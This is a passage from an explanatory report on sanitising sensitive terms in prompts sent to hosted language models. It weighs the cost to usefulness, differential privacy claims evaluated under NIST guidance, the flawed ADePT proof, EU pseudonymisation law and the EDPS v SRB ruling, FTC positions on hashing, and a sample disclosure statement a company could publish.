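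### When the answer depends on the hidden value

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "My age is 46" and then asks for the average age of New York's population. The answer doesn't depend on the user's age, so hiding the age doesn't make the answer less useful. In a conversation about medical symptoms, the age may change the answer.

The bound also applies to a single hidden value. Suppose the guarantee covers only Maria's age, and the user asks what year she will turn 67. Each age from 10 to 99 gives a different answer, so K is 90, and a model that is right 90% of the time needs an ε of at least 6.7. If an answer within five years is good enough, K falls to 9 and the minimum ε to 4.3. How much usefulness a user loses by hiding a term therefore depends mainly on how the answer depends on that term.

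| Task | Role of the hidden term | Can the device restore the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and drafting | The answer repeats it | Yes, by putting the term back |
| Arithmetic | The answer is calculated from it | Only by redoing the calculation |
| Medical dosing | The answer is calculated from it, and errors can do harm | Only by redoing the calculation |
| Questions about a named person or place | The model has to know who or what it is | No |

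Translation scores fell only slightly in Deußer and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o mini's score for English to German fell from 0.30 to 0.27, and the other four models' scores fell by between 0.01 and 0.05. Some loss is likely even when the model translates perfectly, because the score is based on matching words and drops whenever the device fails to restore a stand-in.

**Arithmetic.** Deußer and colleagues also describe a question in which the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. When labels replaced both amounts, the model could not tell which was larger and concluded that the euro had fallen. Noisy numbers keep their approximate size, but even at ε = 1 Preempt's median error on company reports was about 4%, which is more than the 3% difference between the two exchange rates. For calculations, the user can often ask the model for the method and have the device insert the real figures.

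Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, so the right dose is 180 mg. If the device reports the weight as 16 kg, the model will recommend 240 mg, a third too much. The device can correct this if it is programmed to scale the dose in proportion to weight, but then it has little need for the model.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found that replacing a health detail with an invented one can make a model's answer worse than removing the detail. They tried both on 384 prompts, each with five sensitive statements, and used a reward model to give the answers numerical scores. When the user wanted a concrete task done and the statement concerned health, removal scored 14 points higher, the largest gap in their comparison. They attribute this to the model solving the task for the wrong condition. When the user wanted a personal conversation, replacement scored 1.6 points higher,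 since the model could still respond with empathy. The 384 prompts cover six kinds of request and seven kinds of information, so some of these figures may rest on very few prompts. Xiao and colleagues exclude medical treatment from their method because the recipient needs the true value.

**Questions about a named person or place.** Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, give the example "What is the population of Chicago?" If a tool changes Chicago to Los Angeles, the user gets Los Angeles's population labelled as Chicago's. They suggest replacing a town with a similar one nearby, such as San Jose for Palo Alto in a question about the weather. The device then reports San Jose's weather as Palo Alto's, which is usually close enough, but the nearby substitute also tells the provider roughly where the user is.

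Serenari and Lee measured how often such cases arise by having three graduate students examine 866 real ChatGPT prompts containing 1,195 names and similar terms. The students judged that replacing 748 of the terms, or 63%, would change the meaning or noticeably harm the answer. The share was 39% for people, 75% for organisations and 92% for cities and countries. The students agreed on about three quarters of the terms.

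Serenari and Lee's tool, LOPSIDED, leaves terms in place when they matter to the answer. It made a fifth as many harmful replacements as HaS, which replaces nearly everything. They report a privacy error of 8% for LOPSIDED and 3% for HaS, but they count an unreplaced term as an error only if the students considered it safe to replace. The error rates therefore exclude names that reached the provider because they mattered to the answer.

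Results are mixed for questions about documents. Consistent stand-ins should be enough when the answer is in the text, and models did well on Preempt's plot summaries with encrypted names. But RGB, which has the same form, accounts for nearly two thirds of GPT-4o mini's average loss over Deußer and colleagues' eleven benchmarks. Without RGB, the average loss falls from 6.8 points to 2.7. RGB's texts contain about 35 different entities each, compared with about eight characters in the plot summaries, and the labels that replace them tell the model less than realistic names do. Deußer and colleagues did not test which difference was responsible. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised did not help.

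### Predicting the loss before sending

Several researchers have tried to predict on the user's device whether a prompt will still be useful once sanitised. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* does this for sanitisation that adds noise to every word. A small local model carries out the task on both the original and the sanitised text. A statistical model then uses the results to predict how close in meaning the hosted model's output will be to the original text, on a scale where 1 is identical. If the predicted score is too low, the device doesn't send the prompt and uses the small model's answer instead.

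The value of ε alone does not predict usefulness well. At one setting, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 and another fifth above 0.62. For translations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, predictions based only on ε were off by more than 0.1 for 61% of the prompts. That share fell to 24% when the predictions also used the small model's results, and to 8% when the small model also repaired the sanitised text before translation. This was the largest improvement in the tests.

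The method needs a way to judge an answer without knowing the right one. The paper tests it on summaries and translations and describes question answering as difficult to cover. Prediction is therefore least developed for questions about named people and places, where hiding a term does the most harm.

Other tools decide separately for each detail. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) has models choose whether to keep a detail, make it vaguer or remove it, without testing the result. It then compares their choices with the best ones found by a systematic search. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter local model to keep, remove or replace each statement according to what the user wants. When the model prioritised usefulness, 86.8% of the answers were at least as good as the unprotected ones. When it prioritised privacy, 40.5% of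 the sensitive statements were still in the prompt.

Checking whether a sanitised prompt is still useful before sending it can weaken the guarantee, because the decision to send depends on the original prompt. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility* gives the extreme case of a one-word prompt. If only the original word passes the quality check, a provider that knows the rule can conclude that any word it receives is the original. The paper acknowledges that the whole procedure is therefore not differentially private, but considers the risk small for long prompts, where the provider learns only that the overall similarity exceeded a threshold. Resending a prompt with less noise until the answer is good enough is worse, because the provider can combine the versions and the privacy losses add up. Predicting usefulness from the sanitised text alone would add no privacy loss, by the post-processing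 rule, but the predictor could not compare that text with the original.

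## What can truthfully be claimed to users and regulators

A company may run a gateway, a server that replaces sensitive terms in its staff's prompts before they go to the provider. The company then has to describe the gateway in documents such as employee notices, client contracts and replies to data protection authorities. It may want to call the gateway differentially private, which is a mathematical claim, and the resulting text anonymous, which is a legal one. A gateway can meet either standard without meeting the other.

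### Checking a differential privacy claim

In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST's announcement gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. An earlier draft (Near and Darais, 2023) arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top, the unit of privacy just beneath it and data collection at the bottom. Each part depends on the ones below it, so an evaluator has to examine them all. The final version keeps the pyramid, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the privacy software vendor Captain Compliance.

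Near and Darais repeat the usual advice to keep ε at or below 1 and add that values towards 20 did not always protect people in experiments. A gateway has a different ε for each kind of text it handles. It is zero for marked names if the gateway draws a new random table for each prompt, perhaps 1 per year of age difference for ages with Preempt's noise, and infinite for any word left unchanged. A vendor that advertises "ε = 1" for the whole gateway is quoting a figure that applies only to the ages.

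Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways, and they offer a practical test for it. The evaluator writes down two situations an adversary would want to tell apart and checks whether the guarantee treats them as neighbours. In their example, one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sold in October. A guarantee for single purchases hides whether the customer bought one more or one fewer, but it may still let an adversary learn whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

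In the Keller letter, changing a name passes this test if the detector marks both names, but changing a diagnosis fails it. Near and Darais recommend protecting everything a user contributes by default, but they warn that the unit of protection can be difficult or impossible to define for text, because it is often unclear whose data a text is. Their example is an e-mail in which one person describes another, and the Keller letter has the same problem.

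Near and Darais warn against mixing noisy and exact releases of the same data, because the noise in one does not reduce the risk from the other. A sanitised prompt with a noisy age and an exact diagnosis mixes the two in a single text. A provider can therefore truthfully say that its gateway adds differentially private noise to ages, but not that it makes prompts differentially private. Near and Darais also say an advantage of differential privacy is that it treats all information as identifying, so nobody has to sort the identifying parts from the rest. A gateway that relies on a detector loses this advantage, because the detector has to do that sorting.

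The trust model depends on where the gateway runs. Unlike a tool on the user's own device, a gateway on the company's server receives every original prompt, so the staff have to trust the company. If an outside firm runs the gateway, they have to trust that firm as well, and the office is still sending its original prompts to a supplier, just a different one. Near and Darais call a guarantee meaningless if one of its trust assumptions fails. A breach of the original data also nullifies the guarantee, so the evaluator has to ask what happens to the gateway's logs, replacement tables and keys.

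Near and Darais compare implementing differential privacy to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong. NIST strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. Captain Compliance mentions floating-point errors and timing leaks among the risks. Because computers round numbers, some noisy outputs may be possible for only one of two inputs, which again gives an infinite privacy loss. Preempt largely avoids this because it draws noisy ages from a short list of whole numbers. Timing is harder to control if the gateway takes longer to process prompts with many sensitive terms.

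A vendor cannot yet cite a certificate that covers all this. Near and Darais describe their work as a first step towards standards, and they want certification so that non-experts don't have to understand the details. Captain Compliance has a section headed "NIST SP 800-226 Compliance Requirements", but it lists no requirements.

### A proof that did not hold

Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *ADePT*, presented a system from Amazon's Alexa team that rewrites what a user says by converting the sentence into a list of numbers, adding noise to them and generating a new sentence from the result. They wrote, "We theoretically prove that the mechanism is DP". Habernal (2021), an outside researcher, proved in *When differential privacy meets NLP* that the mechanism is not differentially private.

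ADePT's error was in the sensitivity, the most that a change of input can move the numbers before the system adds noise. If a list of n numbers has a straight-line (Euclidean) length greater than a fixed value C, ADePT scales it down to length C. Two lists can then be at most 2C apart in straight-line distance, and ADePT matched its Laplace noise to that figure. But Laplace noise on each number has to match the sum of the absolute differences between the lists, which can reach 2C√n.

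The true ε can therefore be √n times the claimed one, where n is the length of the list of numbers. For 32 numbers, a claimed ε of 1 can mean a true ε of about 5.7. An adversary who is 50% sure of a guess could then become 99.7% sure, whereas the claimed ε would cap this at 73%.

Other researchers accepted the correction. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023), a survey, attributes the error to the sensitivity calculation and mentions two repairs: more noise, or a tighter limit on the length of the lists. Either would make the rewritten sentences worse. Krishna and colleagues had also reported a better balance of privacy and usefulness than a baseline that detects and transforms phrases, but they based that comparison on protection their system did not provide. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2022) treats how well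 the definition applies to unstructured text as an open question.

ADePT's error was more serious than the one in Preempt's printed bound, because Preempt's noise itself is sound. Both errors were published, however, so a buyer should not accept a guarantee just because it is described as "proved". A specialist needs the definition of neighbouring inputs, the sensitivity and the scale of the noise to repeat Habernal's check, so if a vendor keeps any of these secret, buyers have to take its calculations on trust.

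### Pseudonymised data in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not use ε. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information. *Pseudonymisation*, by the Dutch firm ICTRecht, explains that the organisation must keep that information separately and protect it. The gateway's replacement table meets this requirement, but the company website, which names the manager of the Ulm plant, does not. It is therefore doubtful that removing Maria Keller's name is enough to pseudonymise her letter in the legal sense.

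Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone could attribute them to a person using additional information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Only anonymous data fall outside the regulation. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues reported, web searches by a language model are hard to dismiss as an unlikely means of identification.

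The European Data Protection Board confirmed in guidelines adopted in January 2025 that pseudonymised data remain personal data if additional information could link them to an individual, as SCL reported in *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025). Hunton's *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) notes that the guidelines leave open how an organisation should judge in practice whether its pseudonymisation works. For a gateway, that includes how many names a detector may miss.

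Eight months later, on 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether the answer can differ from one recipient to another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, considered compensating shareholders and creditors and invited their comments. It passed pseudonymised comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the agency should have told people about this recipient. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set the annulment aside.

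Under the ruling, whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient depends on the circumstances, particularly whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, from the law firm Baker Botts, points out that that regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's.

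A company could rely on this ruling for some prompts. If the office asks a model to match payments, and the gateway hides every card number and customer name, the provider may have no reasonable way to identify anyone. The prompt would then still be personal data for the company, but not for the provider. The Keller letter is different because the provider can work out who the manager is.

The ruling also means that the company cannot leave the provider out of its privacy notice just because the provider sees only stand-ins. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the court assessed the duty to name recipients from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection. De Bandt, another law firm, concludes in its note on the case that this duty remains even when the data are not personal for the recipient. The court also held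 that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. By the same reasoning, a prompt in which a member of staff gives an opinion may be data about that employee too.

The legal test and the mathematical one can give opposite results. A finite ε for the ages in a letter does not stop the provider from identifying Maria from her job. A prompt that shows whether the user typed "Draft" or "Write" has an infinite privacy loss under the strict definition, but may identify nobody.

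### A proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data, Article 4(1), as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the amendment would establish that data are not necessarily personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly objected, and the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

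The member states rejected the proposed new definition too. Their position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*, keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage still described the changes as planned on 17 November 2026. For now, a company has to describe its gateway under the existing definition and the 2025 ruling.

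### Claims of anonymity in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that make deceptive privacy claims. Its staff wrote in July 2024 that hashed data are not anonymous. A hashed e-mail address or phone number looks random, but anyone who can compute the hash function can try all likely inputs. In 2012 Ed Felten, then the FTC's chief technologist, estimated that reversing the hash of a Social Security number took less time than getting a cup of coffee. The staff now say it takes seconds.

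FTC staff's main objection to hashing would apply even if nobody could reverse the hash, because the same input always gives the same string, which can be used to follow a person over time. In its 2015 complaint against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones, the FTC called the hashed device address a "persistent unique identifier". The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed e-mail addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them to its users. In 2023 it brought a complaint against the fertility app Premom, which had promised to share only "non-identifiable data" but passed on advertising and device identifiers.

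A gateway with a secret key resists the guessing attack because the provider cannot compute the stand-ins itself. But if the gateway always replaces Maria Keller with Anna Vogt, then Anna Vogt is a persistent identifier. Drawing new stand-ins for each prompt solves this problem for names but not for the rest of the text. The staff hold that data are anonymous only if nobody can ever associate them with a person, and a gateway that sends free text cannot guarantee that.

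### What toolmakers have claimed

Most of the claims in the table come from researchers, who usually state claims more carefully than vendors do. "Supported" means the proof covers the claim for the unit named. The ratings apply to the makers' claims, not to how well their tools protect anyone.

| Maker | Claim | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues (SanText) | Metric differential privacy between any two words | Supported | Applies to one word at a time, and ε depends on the scale of the embeddings |
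| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (Preempt) | Formal privacy guarantees for sensitive terms | Supported with conditions | Needs a sound cipher, the corrected bound, repeats listed as leakage and a detector that found the terms |
| Batan Arachchige and colleagues | Differential privacy for characters | Supported with conditions | An ε of 6 per character is 48 for an eight-letter name |
| Agyemang and colleagues (LLM-Redactor) | The guarantee of redaction is the detector's recall | Supported with conditions | True as an average over prompts like those in the test |
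| Liu, Wang and colleagues (Rap-LI) | A limit on the privacy loss for whole prompts | Unsupported as published | Most pairs of words have different candidate lists, and the cap on budgets depends on the prompt |
| Krishna and colleagues (ADePT) | "We theoretically prove that the mechanism is DP" | Unsupported | Too little noise for the true sensitivity |
| Captain Compliance | Differential privacy handles repeated releases "without compounding privacy risks" | Unsupported | Losses add up under composition |

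Captain Compliance describes differential privacy in general and attributes the statement to the NIST guide, but Near and Darais wrote the opposite in the guide's draft. A customer who believed Captain Compliance's version would see no reason to ask for an ε per user.

The promise in NIST's example, that re-identification is impossible, is unsupported for any gateway that leaves free text in place.

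### A statement a company could make

Suppose a company's gateway handles single prompts for drafting letters, without follow-up messages. It draws new random stand-ins for people and places in every prompt and adds Preempt's noise to ages at ε = 0.2 per year, shared among all ages in the prompt. After a user's tenth prompt with an age in it, the gateway replaces further ages with a blank. Near and Darais call such a cap bounding contributions, and without one the total for a user has no limit. The company could publish the following, with its own test results in place of the invented ones:

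> The gateway replaces names of people and places in your prompt and changes ages, but the provider receives everything else as you typed it, including illnesses, job titles, dates and instructions. The provider cannot tell your prompt from the same prompt with other names and places in it, as long as the gateway recognises those too, so for these terms ε is 0, per prompt and per user. It can still see how many people you mention and which sentences concern the same person. For two prompts that differ only in ages, by up to five years each, ε is at most 1 per prompt and 10 per user over ten prompts. The per-prompt figure meaningfully limits what the provider can learn, but the per-user figure is weak, and a provider that sees all ten prompts may become almost certain of an age. Prompts that your colleagues write about the same person add to this total. In a test on 2,000 of our letters, the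 gateway missed 1.2% of names, 5% of places and 2% of ages, and the provider receives missed terms unchanged. Unusual names are more likely to be missed. The provider may also be able to work out whom your prompt is about from the remaining text, your account or other sources, so your prompt should not contain any fact that the provider must not learn.

Readers may take 1.2% as the risk for a whole letter, so the company might add that a letter with ten names has a risk of about one in nine, if the misses are independent. It should also say who runs the gateway and how long the gateway keeps the original prompts. It should name the random number generator too, because ε = 0 assumes the provider cannot predict the draws.

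This statement is for the person who types the prompt. Maria Keller never sees the gateway, and the company owes her a separate notice that names the provider as a recipient of her data. If her colleague leaves the diagnosis in the letter, the notice is accurate only if it includes the fact that the provider receives information about her health.
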